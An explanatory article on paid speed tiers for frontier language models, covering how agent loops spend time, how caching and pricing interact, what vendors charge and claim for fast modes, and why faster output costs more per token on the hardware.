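# Fast inference modes for frontier language models: how they work, what agent tasks cost under them, and how much of the work people can review

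## What a speed tier changes, and what an agent does with its time

A speed tier is an option to run the same AI model faster or slower at a different price. Developers of the most capable language models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), sell access to them through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to a model and receive text in return. For some models, customers can now choose the speed of each response. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes one such option, which produces output from the same model at up to 2.5 times the standard rate for a higher price.

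The choice of speed tier matters particularly for agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as searching files, editing them, running tests and reading the results. Writing is only part of such a task, so a model that writes 2.5 times faster shortens the whole task by a smaller factor. The task's cost also depends on more than the amount of text the model writes.

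### Reading and writing

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes how the model generates them. The server splits the input into tokens and maps each one to a whole number from a fixed vocabulary, so the programming keyword "const" might become 1978 and "await" 4293. The model runs these numbers through its weights, the billions of values set during training, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "const x = await", "fetch" gets a high probability and "banana" almost none. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the list and repeats the computation. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 passes through the weights, and this loop accounts for most of the user's wait.

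A model reads tokens faster than it writes them. It can process the input tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start, but each token it writes depends on the ones before it. Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decode. During prefill, the model also stores intermediate results in the KV cache, which it uses for every token it writes, according to ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, a newsletter article that draws on conversations with OpenAI engineers. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, tells customers that a token in the prompt generally adds little time compared with a token in the answer.

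Two measures of speed correspond to this division. Time to first token, in the definition of Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, runs from the moment the customer sends the prompt to the moment the model generates the first token of its response. It takes in the reading phase and any wait in a queue. Output speed is the number of tokens per second after that point. The time for a complete answer is then roughly

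time to first token + (output tokens ÷ output speed).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first token arrives after 2 seconds and the model then writes 50 tokens per second. A 2,000-token answer takes 42 seconds. If output speed rises by a factor of 2.5 and nothing else changes, the same answer takes 18 seconds, which is 2.3 times as fast. A 100-token answer goes from 4 seconds to 2.8, which is only 1.4 times as fast. This difference matters in practice because Anthropic states that fast mode improves output speed, not time to first token.

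"Output" includes more than the text a user sees. A current model usually writes out some reasoning before it answers, and it writes instructions to other software when it needs a file or a search result. As Hallie points out, these are ordinary output tokens from the same loop, and Anthropic bills them at the same rate as the final answer. A higher output speed therefore shortens the time the model takes to write its reasoning and instructions as well as its answer.

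### One agent run

A model can only take in tokens and generate more, so a surrounding program, called the harness, opens files and runs commands for it. An agent run is the exchange between the two. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ByteByteGo follows a sample request through that loop, in which a user asks Codex to find a bug in a shop's checkout, fix it and run the tests.

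The harness first builds a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to OpenAI's servers. The model reads the prompt and writes a tool call, a short structured instruction, in this case to search the code for "checkout timeout". The harness runs the search in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. Depending on the user's settings, it may have to wait for permission first. The model generates nothing for this task until the harness appends the search result to the conversation and sends it back. The model then reads the addition and writes the next call, perhaps to open one of the files the search found. The cycle continues until the model writes a message to the user with no tool call in it, which ends the turn.

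Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, though most contain far fewer. The best public record of ordinary use is *TraceLab* (2026), a collection of sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Codex over roughly eight months. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on the software that converts text to tokens, reports that the released data contains 4,265 sessions, 357,161 model calls and 432,510 tool calls. That is about 84 model calls per session, and a session often spans several user requests.

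Each of these calls carries the entire conversation so far. If the model had to reprocess all of it every time, the work would grow with the square of the conversation's length. Prompt caching avoids this by keeping the intermediate results from the previous call. Because the harness only adds to the end of the conversation, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and the model has to compute only the addition. The prefix must match exactly, and Bolin reports that an early version of Codex caused cache misses by listing some of its tools in an inconsistent order from one request to the next.

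In *TraceLab*, the median model call reuses about 119,000 cached tokens, reads 875 new ones and writes 214. For every token written, the model reads about four new tokens and reuses more than 500 cached ones. *TraceLab* reports that outputs were shorter than expected, given how much current models reason, because frequent tool calls split the writing into short stretches.

These proportions explain why providers that sell faster inference focus on output speed. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the agents it measured took in up to 560 times as many tokens as they wrote, but only 1.5 to 7.3 input tokens per output token were new. The cache covered the history, so prefill took a small fraction of the model's working time and most of the remaining work was decoding.

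The model's working time is only part of the run. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026), OpenAI estimated how long its coding models take on a task by adding four terms: output tokens divided by output speed, new input tokens divided by reading speed, the time the tools take, and network overhead. Faster generation shrinks the first term, but a three-minute test suite still takes three minutes under any tier. For this reason, *CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code sessions, argues that measures of a single request, such as time to first token, miss how efficiently an agent gets through its chain of steps, and favors the time to complete a session.

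OpenAI's sum also has no term for the user, which is a large omission in practice. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of traffic from three deployed applications, one of them a coding agent with 35,037 sessions, and found that sessions spend far more time idle than executing. Laboratory tests leave out some causes of this idle time, such as people stopping to think or to approve an action. Users aren't necessarily attending to a session while it is idle, since they may be away from the computer. But the finding does mean that the time a session stays open is a poor measure of how long the model worked.

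Pauses also reduce how much of a conversation stays cached. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that, by default, a cache entry expires after five minutes unless another request uses it, and that the five minutes start when a request begins, not when the answer ends. If an answer takes four minutes, the user has about one minute to reply before the conversation drops out of the cache. At 2.5 times the speed, the same answer would take 96 seconds and leave nearly three and a half minutes. *TokTier* computed from the *TraceLab* data that the cached share of a call averages 96% after a gap of less than a minute, 70% after five to fifteen minutes and 17% after more than an hour. Most misses occur between the agent's last output and the user's next message, when a person is reading, thinking or typing.

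### Three prices

New input, cached input and output have separate prices because they take the provider different amounts of work. For Claude Opus 5.5 at standard speed, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache and $20 per million tokens of output. Placing new input in the cache for five minutes raises its price from $4 to $5. An output token costs a hundred times as much as a cached one, but an agent reuses so many cached tokens that they can still make up most of the bill. *TokTier* calculates that cache reads accounted for 59.5% of the money spent in the *TraceLab* sessions.

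A customer who pays for speed therefore needs to know how it affects all three prices and the cache itself. OpenAI still discounts cached input when a request runs faster, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. Anthropic keeps separate caches for fast and standard speeds. It warns that a Claude Code user who first turns on fast mode mid-conversation pays the full fast price for the entire history. This charge is smallest at the start of a session.

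### Faster generation, a better place in the queue, or another model

Companies use "fast" to advertise several different things. Claude's fast mode is the clearest example of faster generation. Anthropic says it runs the same model, with the same weights, in a faster configuration, with no change in intelligence or capabilities. A customer who exceeds the limit for fast requests gets an error and must either wait or resend the request at standard speed.

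For a premium, Google's *Priority inference* sends Gemini requests to the queues its servers treat as most critical, ahead of standard traffic. Google offers response times of seconds, where standard requests may take seconds to minutes. It gives no figure for tokens per second and does not claim that the model writes faster once it has started. If a customer sends more priority requests than the limit allows, the surplus runs as standard traffic at the standard price. An agent that makes 84 calls can save waiting time on each one when there is a queue, but the premium may save it little time when traffic is light.

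A product's name doesn't reliably show which of the two it offers. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI renamed its Priority processing option Fast mode and, for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, made it up to 2.5 times faster than standard. Requests still labeled "priority" get the same service. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises faster generation and a steadier speed during peak demand, so customers buy some of both.

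GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI released in February 2026, belongs to neither group. It produces more than 1,000 tokens per second, but OpenAI describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's *Speed*, a help page for Codex users, calls it "less-capable." The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports that it scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of software tasks for agents, against 77.3% for the larger model, so it failed nearly twice as many tasks. It also works differently, in that it makes minimal edits and does not run tests unless the user asks. At launch it could hold at most 128,000 tokens of conversation, barely more than the median call in *TraceLab* contains.

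Until recently, real-time speed typically meant using a smaller or more specialized model, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which announced a tier that runs the full GPT-5.6 Sol at many times its standard speed. Here, "speed tier" refers only to faster generation and queue priority, because only these leave the model unchanged. With a smaller model such as Codex-Spark, a customer who gets worse results can't tell whether the task was hard or the model was too small without running the task again on the larger model.

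A fourth way to save time is to have the model do less. Several Claude models accept an effort setting, from "low" to "max", which changes how much the model reasons, how many files it reads and how often it checks its work, but not its weights. In an example by Hallie, the same prompt produces about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at low. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, lower effort also means fewer and terser tool calls, which saves time running tools as well as generating text. Anthropic acknowledges that the lowest level loses some capability. For its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, it says that when an agent's prompt is long, low effort makes the model more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop too soon.

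Lower effort and a speed tier are easy to confuse because both make the answer come sooner. Lower effort saves time and money by using fewer tokens, while a speed tier delivers the same kind of work faster at a higher price per token. Users can combine the two, as Anthropic suggests for straightforward tasks. For long autonomous tasks, it recommends standard speed.

If a customer keeps the same model and effort setting and pays only for speed, each token costs more. The agent may need about as many tokens as before, so the task may cost more too. The added speed may also affect the person responsible for the task. In OpenAI's account of how its staff use Ultrafast during system failures, engineers "remain responsible for judgment and deployment", and they receive the evidence they have to judge in a fraction of the time.

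## The speed tiers on sale and their prices

In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both charged twice the standard price per token for a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI also sold a faster tier, Ultrafast, at three or six times the standard price, depending on the model. A tier's price multiple is its price per token divided by the same model's standard price. The multiple is more useful than the dollar price for judging what speed costs, because standard prices changed several times during the year.

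### Anthropic's fast mode

Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at six times the standard price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that the model cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens at standard speed, and $30 and $150 in fast mode. The fast prices rose to $60 and $225 once the input passed 200,000 tokens. A long agent session could pass that threshold and be billed at the higher rate from then on. Anthropic halved the fast prices until February 16, so the first customers paid three times the standard rate.

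Developers could use the mode in Claude Code and in several other companies' products, including the code editor Cursor and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, while Anthropic kept a waiting list for the API. Copilot charged by request rather than by token, and it counted each fast Opus 4.6 request as 30 baseline requests. The baseline was not Opus 4.6 at standard speed, so the multiplier of 30 is not the price increase for speed alone.

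With Claude Opus 4.8, in May, Anthropic cut the price of fast mode to twice the standard price. Fast output fell from $150 to $50 per million tokens, and the claimed speed was still up to 2.5 times standard. The prices alone don't show whether fast requests had become cheaper to serve or Anthropic had accepted a smaller margin. Anthropic has also dropped the surcharge for long conversations and now charges one fast price across the full window of a million tokens. Fast mode became generally available on Claude Opus 5.5 in October, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For conversations of more than 200,000 tokens, the price of fast Opus output had therefore fallen 82% in eight months, from $225 to $40 per million tokens.

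Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* gives its standard price as $8 and $40 and its fast price as $16 and $80. For $40 per million output tokens, a customer can have either Opus 5.5 at up to 2.5 times its usual speed or Fable 5.2 at ordinary speed. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for daily work and Fable 5.2 for ambitious, open-ended technical projects. It offers no fast mode for its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models.

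Companies that use the API pay for fast tokens along with the rest of their usage. Subscribers to a Claude plan pay for them from usage credits, a separate balance, even if they have usage left in their plan. Anthropic shows individual subscribers their total spending from credits but does not list fast mode separately, so they cannot easily see what it cost. In Team and Enterprise plans, fast mode stays off until an owner enables it. An organization can also make every session start at standard speed, which Anthropic suggests for controlling costs where people run several sessions at once.

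Access to fast mode in Claude Code also depends on the customer's cloud provider. Users can turn it on through Anthropic's own API and, for Fable 5.2, through Google Cloud's Agent Platform. They can't use it through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or the Claude Platform on AWS.

Anthropic also withdraws fast mode from older models quickly. It announced the end of fast mode for Opus 4.7 on June 25 and removed it on July 24, although users could still run the model at standard speed. Opus 4.8 loses fast mode on November 30, about six months after the price cut, and after that the API rejects fast requests for it. A company that has tested an agent on one model may therefore have to switch models to keep fast mode.

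### OpenAI's fast mode and Ultrafast

OpenAI first used the name "fast mode" in Codex. In May 2026, the mode offered 1.5 times the standard speed, and OpenAI charged for it in credits, the unit it uses to meter Codex use under a ChatGPT plan. Fast mode used credits at twice the standard rate with GPT-5.4 and 2.5 times the standard rate with GPT-5.5, so the price rose by more than the speed with both models. Developers who connected Codex through an API key could not use those credits for fast mode.

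The API offer that OpenAI renamed on July 30 was more generous. Fast mode ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster, at list prices of $10 for input and $60 for output. A later promotion, running until November 30, cut those prices to $8 and $40, twice the promotional standard rate.

On August 13, two weeks after the renaming, OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a tier that ran GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 output tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed, on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. Only selected customers could use it, and Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* reported that OpenAI had announced no price, usage quota or service guarantee.

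OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a standard price of $10 for input and $50 for output, and twice that for fast mode. The company's price list still had no entry for Ultrafast on September 27. OpenAI introduced that tier for Astra on September 29 and for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on October 8. It claimed a speed of up to 8 times standard, down from 14 times in the August preview.

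In October, OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* still described the Astra version as an alpha for organizations that had been given access. By November 25, every GPT-6 Astra user had both fast mode and Ultrafast, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Ultrafast can keep GPT-6.1 Sol requests in the European Union, but it offers only United States or global processing for Astra, which limits the options of customers with rules about where their data may go.

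OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November, lists Ultrafast at six times the standard rate for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. At that rate, Astra costs $60 for input and $300 for output, and Sol costs $12 for input and $60 for output. Ultrafast costs three times as much per token as fast mode, and its maximum speed is about 3.2 times as high.

OpenAI then released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The new Astra costs $8 and $40 at standard speed, 20% less than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new Sol still costs $2 and $10. Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate for both models through February 28, 2027, and six times from March 1.

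During the introductory period, GPT-6.2 Sol on Ultrafast costs $30 per million output tokens, less than GPT-6.2 Astra at standard speed. Customers can therefore get faster output and pay less per token by moving down one model, from Astra to Sol. This price advantage ends in March, when the Ultrafast price for Sol doubles to $60. A business building a product around Ultrafast this winter would need to budget for the higher rate.

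The price multiple applies to every kind of token, including cached tokens that an agent reuses. On GPT-6 Astra, cached tokens cost $1 per million at standard speed and $6 on Ultrafast. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the corresponding prices are $0.40 and, until March, $1.20. Cached tokens accounted for more than half of the spending in the *TraceLab* sessions, so for a similar agent the fivefold gap between $6 and $1.20 may matter more than the gap in output prices.

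### Queue priority and slower service

Google's Priority inference costs 75 to 100% more than standard inference. The upper end matches the price multiple of fast mode at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Priority only moves requests ahead in the queue.

The same companies also charge less to customers who can wait. Google sells its Flex and Batch tiers at half price. OpenAI has also offered Flex and Batch tiers at half price, but it is withdrawing Flex and will not add it to new models. For several current models, OpenAI now takes 30% off background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window.

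A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 in a batch, $24 within eight hours, $28 within two hours, $40 at standard speed, $80 in fast mode and $120 on Ultrafast. From March, the Ultrafast price will be $240, twelve times the batch price.

The table lists the main paid tiers. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and a dash means the figure is not in the company's announcement or price list.

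| Vendor and tier | Model | Date | Claimed speed | Price multiple | Input / output | Access and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fast mode | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | up to 2.5× | 6× | $30 / $150 | Claude Code and partner products; API waiting list; since ended |
| Anthropic, fast mode | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× | $10 / $50 | Research preview; ends November 30 |
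| Anthropic, fast mode | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× | $8 / $40 | General availability; subscribers pay with usage credits |
| Anthropic, fast mode | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× | $16 / $80 | API access depends on usage tier; also on Google Cloud |
| OpenAI, Codex fast mode | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 1.5× | 2×, 2.5× | credits | ChatGPT sign-in |
| OpenAI, fast mode | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 30, 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× | $8 / $40 | Promotional price until November 30; $10 / $60 in July |
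| OpenAI, Ultrafast preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | August 13, 2026 | up to 14× | – | – | Selected customers |
| OpenAI, fast mode | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× | $20 / $100 | No latency guarantee |
| OpenAI, Ultrafast | GPT-6 Astra | September 29, 2026 | up to 8× | 6× | $60 / $300 | First an alpha, now all Astra users |
| OpenAI, Ultrafast | GPT-6.1 Sol | October 8, 2026 | up to 8× | 6× | $12 / $60 | Data residency in the US and EU |
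| OpenAI, fast mode | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | – | 2× | $16 / $80 | |
| OpenAI, Ultrafast | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | – | 3×, then 6× | $24 / $120, then $48 / $240 | Price rises March 1, 2027 |
| OpenAI, fast mode | GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | – | 2× | $4 / $20 | |
| OpenAI, Ultrafast | GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | – | 3×, then 6× | $6 / $30, then $12 / $60 | Price rises March 1, 2027 |
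| Google, Priority | Gemini models | 2026 | – | 1.75× to 2× | – | Surplus requests run as standard traffic |

### What "up to" commits the seller to

Nearly every speed in the table is a maximum. "Up to 2.5 times" could mean a typical gain of 2.4 times or 1.3 times, and the customer pays the same price per token either way. Diario TI criticized the Ultrafast preview on these grounds, because OpenAI had not published a method for working out what share of requests reached the top speed. Anthropic states its gain relative to standard speed but doesn't give the standard speed in tokens per second, so a buyer can't convert the claim into seconds without measuring first.

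OpenAI published enough about GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly estimate its speeds in tokens per second. If 750 tokens per second is 14 times the standard speed, the standard speed is about 54 tokens per second, and 2.5 times that is about 134. These estimates are rough because the 750 and the 14 are both maxima and may not describe the same request.

In July, OpenAI published a latency guarantee for GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode of more than 80 tokens per second, 99% of the time. That is about 1.5 times the estimated standard speed, compared with the advertised maximum of 2.5 times. OpenAI measures this by the median request in each five-minute period, so up to half of the requests in a period can be slower without breaching the guarantee. Only Enterprise customers get the guarantee, and those with eligible agreements may receive service credits if OpenAI misses the target.

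Excluding the wait for the first token, a 2,000-token answer would take about 37 seconds at the estimated standard speed, 25 seconds at the guaranteed speed, 15 seconds at the advertised maximum for fast mode and under 3 seconds at the Ultrafast maximum. OpenAI does not guarantee the fast mode maximum, so a product designed around 15-second answers may get them in 25 seconds instead.

A more expensive fast mode doesn't always come with a stronger speed guarantee. In the same July list, GPT-5.5 cost more in fast mode than GPT-5.6 Sol, at $12.50 and $75, but its guaranteed speed was only 50 tokens per second. OpenAI says that fast mode for GPT-6 Astra, which doubles the price of each token, does not include a latency guarantee. Enterprise customers of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and cheaper model, get a contractual minimum speed.

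### Rate limits and the return to standard speed

Providers cap how many tokens a customer can send and receive per minute. Whether fast requests have a separate cap affects how much fast work a customer can do and how much other traffic it can send at the same time.

Anthropic sets a separate rate limit for fast mode. Heavy use of fast mode doesn't count against the limit for standard Opus requests, but customers can reach the fast limit while they still have standard capacity left. OpenAI counts fast and standard requests to the same model against one limit. A faster agent uses about the same number of tokens in less time, so it takes up more of that limit each minute. In September, OpenAI set the limit for GPT-6 Astra at 500,000 tokens per minute for the lowest paid tier and 40 million for the highest.

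OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic may grow. Once a customer reaches a million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Growing from one million to five million tokens per minute at that pace takes about an hour. A company that starts a large group of agents at once will exceed that pace. At the median call size in *TraceLab*, about eight calls per minute add up to a million input tokens, so even a modest group could reach the threshold if cached tokens count toward it.

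OpenAI moves some of the excess requests to standard speed and charges the standard price for them. OpenAI says this happens only rarely, when fast mode is already performing below its usual level and the customer's traffic is growing too quickly. The customer's program receives no error, but a field in the response records which tier handled the request. An agent could slow down partway through a task without anyone noticing, unless its developer logs that field.

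Anthropic leaves that decision to the customer. Its API returns an error that includes the time when fast capacity will be available again, and by default Anthropic's programming library waits and retries up to twice. Anthropic says the wait is typically short because the allowance refills continuously. Developers who would rather not wait can turn off the retries and use Anthropic's sample code to fall back to standard speed.

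Claude Code makes that switch automatically when the limit runs out. It continues the session at standard speed and price, turns the fast-mode icon gray, and returns to fast mode after a cooldown. Anthropic keeps separate caches for the two speeds, so each switch can make the user pay again for the model to read some or all of the conversation.

Anthropic's API also changes speed without an error in one case. A fast request to the retired Opus 4.6 configuration, sent with the header from the original preview, succeeds but runs at standard speed. The response reports the speed as "standard", but old software can keep requesting fast mode and appear to work normally.

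Customers can also be charged for fast mode without choosing it for a particular task. OpenAI lets them make it the default for a whole project, and it then gradually applies to every request that doesn't name a tier. OpenAI advises against running large data-processing jobs this way. Anthropic doesn't allow fast mode in its discounted Batch API, so jobs sent there can't incur fast charges by mistake.

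### Measured speeds

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that benchmarks AI models and the services that run them, publishes output speeds for many of them, which can help customers check the claimed speeds. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, an announcement on the Cerebras website, Er (2026) used those figures to claim that Ultrafast ran 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5 and five times faster than Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode.

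Artificial Analysis had measured Fable 5 at about 68 tokens per second and fast Opus 4.8 at about 150, compared with Ultrafast's 750. Anthropic gives no speed in tokens per second, but at the measured speed, fast Opus 4.8 would have written a 2,000-token answer in about 13 seconds. That speed is also close to the 134 tokens per second estimated above as the maximum for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's fast mode, so the two companies' fast modes may run at similar speeds as well as at similar multiples.

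The figure doesn't confirm that fast mode is 2.5 times as fast as standard. Opus 4.8 would have to write about 60 tokens per second at standard speed for that to be true, and the Cerebras comparison doesn't include its standard speed. Fable 5 is a different model, so its speed can't be used instead.

The comparison also favors Cerebras, which supplies the hardware for Ultrafast, because it sets the highest speed claimed for Ultrafast against speeds that an outside company measured for the other services. If Ultrafast typically ran at 500 tokens per second, it would be a little over three times as fast as Opus 4.8 in fast mode, rather than five. The evidence that Ultrafast is much faster than fast mode is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple.

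Customers can measure the output speed of a request by dividing the number of output tokens billed by the time between the first and last pieces of the answer. To find the speed-up they are paying for, they can repeat the test at standard speed with the same model and prompts, at a similar time of day.

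## Serving fewer requests at once: why faster output costs more per token

A provider can make a model write faster by letting fewer customers share the same chips. The chips cost as much per hour as before but produce fewer tokens in total, so each token costs more. The cost rises slowly at first, then steeply as the model approaches the highest speed the chips allow.

### One read of the weights for many requests

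A model makes a full pass through its weights for every token it writes. The weights are too large to stay in the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, so they sit in separate memory beside it, and the chip must reread them on each pass. With a single request, the reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), a paper on what response-time targets cost providers, works through the example of a small model whose 7 billion weights occupy 14 GB. An Nvidia A100, an older GPU (the type of chip most providers use), reads about 2,000 GB per second. One pass therefore takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits one request to about 145 tokens per second, although the chip's arithmetic units could handle something like 10,000.

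Providers use this spare arithmetic capacity by serving many requests in one pass. The chip reads a block of weights once, applies it to the latest token of every request and moves on to the next block. Engineers call the group a batch and each pass a step. Every step adds one token to each request. *ShuntServe* (2026), which describes a system for running models on cheap, interruptible cloud GPUs, notes that a larger batch adds very little to the time per step, because the requests share one read of the weights. If a larger batch added no time, doubling the batch would halve the cost per token. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on training models to give shorter answers, assumes this in its cost estimates.

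The assumption fails for long conversations. Requests share the weights, but each has its own KV cache, which stores results from its conversation so far. The chips generally have to read that cache at every step too. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the cache at about 60 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 360 KB for Mistral Large 2. In Mistral Large 2, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 GB, while the model's weights take up 244 GB. Once a batch contains more than about seven such conversations, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. Coding agents often work at this length, and the median call in *TraceLab* is longer.

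### How cost rises with speed

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, gives a formula for the time the chips spend reading memory in each step:

step time = (weights + batch size × memory per request) ÷ bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can read per second. Each request gets one token per step, so its output speed is 1 ÷ step time. The chips cost a fixed amount per second, and each step produces as many tokens as there are requests in the batch, so the cost per token is proportional to step time ÷ batch size.

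In an invented example, a group of chips reads 60 TB per second, the model's weights occupy 480 GB, and each request needs 2 GB of cache. By Erdil's figure for DeepSeek-V3, 2 GB would hold about 33,000 tokens of conversation. With 480 requests in the batch, the chips read 480 GB of weights and 960 GB of cache at every step. That takes 24 milliseconds, so each request gets about 42 tokens per second.

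To generate each response 2.5 times faster, the chips must finish a step in 9.6 milliseconds, which is long enough to read 576 GB. The weights account for 480 GB of that, leaving 96 GB for caches, enough for 48 requests. The chips now produce 48 tokens every 9.6 milliseconds instead of 480 every 24. Total output per second falls to a quarter, so each token costs four times as much.

| Batch size | Step time | Tokens per second, each request | Speed | Tokens per second, all requests | Cost per token |
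|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 24 ms | 42 | 1× | 20,000 | 1× |
| 120 | 12 ms | 83 | 2× | 10,000 | 2× |
| 48 | 9.6 ms | 104 | 2.5× | 5,000 | 4× |
| 1 | 8.03 ms | 124 | 2.99× | 124 | 161× |

Doubling the large batch's speed doubles the cost per token, and raising it to 2.5 times doubles the cost again. Even the smallest batch needs at least 8 milliseconds per step, because the chips take that long to read the weights. The top speed is therefore 3 times that of the large batch. Going faster requires other methods, such as drafting several tokens ahead or using chips with faster memory.

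The same arithmetic gives a general rule. If the fastest possible speed on a set of chips is *m* times the standard speed, a tier that runs at *r* times the standard speed raises the cost per token by a factor of

(*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − *r*).

In the example, *m* is 3 and *r* is 2.5, which gives 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4. The rule does not include the size of each request's cache. If every request needed 4 GB instead of 2, the chips could serve only 240 requests at the standard speed and 24 at the fast speed. Tokens would cost twice as much at both speeds, and fast tokens would still cost four times as much as standard ones. Anthropic's early prices followed the same pattern. The Decoder reported that for inputs of more than 200,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 output cost 1.5 times the usual price at both speeds, so fast output still cost six times as much as standard output.

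Larger batches save comparatively little. Even an unlimited batch would lower the cost per token in the example by only a third, because the cache reads grow with the batch. *SARA* (2026), a paper on allocating hardware for agent services, derives the same kind of limit, which depends on memory bandwidth and the size of each request's cache. *SLIM* (2026) measured the effect in four older models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights. Total output rose almost in proportion to batch size at first, then leveled off well before the memory was full, while responses kept getting slower. A provider therefore gains little by slowing standard service beyond a certain point.

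### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores the time spent on arithmetic. In a large enough batch, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and adding requests then slows every request without making tokens cheaper. Erdil gives a formula for the batch size at which the two times are equal when conversations are short. With the rated figures for Nvidia's H100 and 16-bit weights, that batch size is about 300 requests.

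Communication between chips matters more at higher speeds. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so providers split them across several, which must combine their partial results a few times in every layer of the model. Adding chips adds bandwidth and shortens the time spent reading weights, but the chips also need time to exchange results. Without these delays, providers could quadruple the speed for every doubling of cost per token, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's study.

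Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer. Each takes at least 6.8 microseconds with Nvidia's standard software, and starting each piece of computation takes about 4 microseconds more. In a model with 80 layers, these delays would add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token, even if its memory were infinitely fast.

Newer hardware has the same problem. In its *InferenceX Articles*, the research company SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has enough bandwidth to run GLM-5 at about 3,000 tokens per second for a single user. The fastest result from conventional software in its data was about 256 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to the time the chips lose starting and synchronizing many small computations. That lost time matters little at ordinary speeds.

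The formula also assumes that the chips read all the weights at every step. Most of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides each layer into many blocks of weights called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek R1 has 256 of these experts per layer and uses eight per token. A single request therefore needs a small part of the weights, while a large batch needs nearly all of them. If tokens spread evenly across the experts, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 4 uses about 12% of the experts, a batch of 32 about 64%, and a batch of 128 about 98%. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports 50 to 60% at a batch of about 32.

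Smaller batches of such a model can therefore run faster than the formula predicts. *RoofLang* (2026), which models the trade-off between each user's speed and total output, finds that the top speed depends mainly on how long the chips take to read the weights active in a step. The example's 8-millisecond minimum would be too high for a mixture-of-experts model and too low for a model that loses a lot of time to communication.

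### Published cost curves

Erdil calculated the lowest cost at each speed for several models on H100 chips rented at $2 an hour. For Llama 3.1 405B, a good compromise between speed and price was 61 tokens per second at $1.31 per million tokens, with eight chips and a batch of 58. The highest possible speed was 122 tokens per second, with 48 chips serving a single request. At the same rent, that costs about $219 per million tokens, which is 167 times the cost for twice the speed. This comparison exaggerates the cost of speed, because a slightly larger batch would probably run almost as fast and cost far less per token.

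For the five models Erdil compared, the maximum speed on that hardware was only 1.6 to 2 times the speed at the compromise, so a provider already running at the compromise could not have offered a mode 2.5 times faster at any price. If Anthropic and OpenAI deliver their advertised maximum speedup, their standard service must run at no more than 40% of the speed they can reach.

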